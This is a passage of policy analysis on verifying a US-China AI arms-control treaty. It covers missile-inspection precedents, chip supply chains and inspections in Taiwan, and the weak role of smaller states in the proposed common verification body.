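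Missiles were easier to check than AI models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of the SS-20, which the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. The two looked the same from outside but carried different warheads, so inspectors relied on physical measurements that experts on both sides could confirm. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI model will cause harm. If American and Chinese laboratories tested the same model and disagreed, they would need a shared method to find out why. This is a good reason for common tests, though the two powers could run them in one jointly secured laboratory in each country rather than in a third country.

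Direct checking is also less developed than the missile precedents suggest. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to detect violations and enforce rules, does not cover how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was policing its own companies properly. It warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may arise before technical limits do.

The supply of chips is a stronger reason for a common body. The draft treaty would track every new AI chip from the factory, but the two powers do not control all the factories. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Taiwan would be very unlikely to admit inspectors from Beijing, and Beijing would not rely on American inspectors' reports from Taiwan. Both might accept inspectors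 from a common body. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the IAEA's inspections of Taiwan's nuclear facilities, which take place under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States although Taiwan is not a member of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

Smaller states would also want evidence they could examine themselves, because they would be reluctant to take the two rivals' word about each other. But the body in the draft treaty would give them little independence. The United States and China would approve its budget, pay for it, appoint its director and hold vetoes over its work, while other governments would join the Council's discussions only by invitation. Basing the body in Singapore would do little for these governments unless the treaty also gave them votes and the right to see the evidence.
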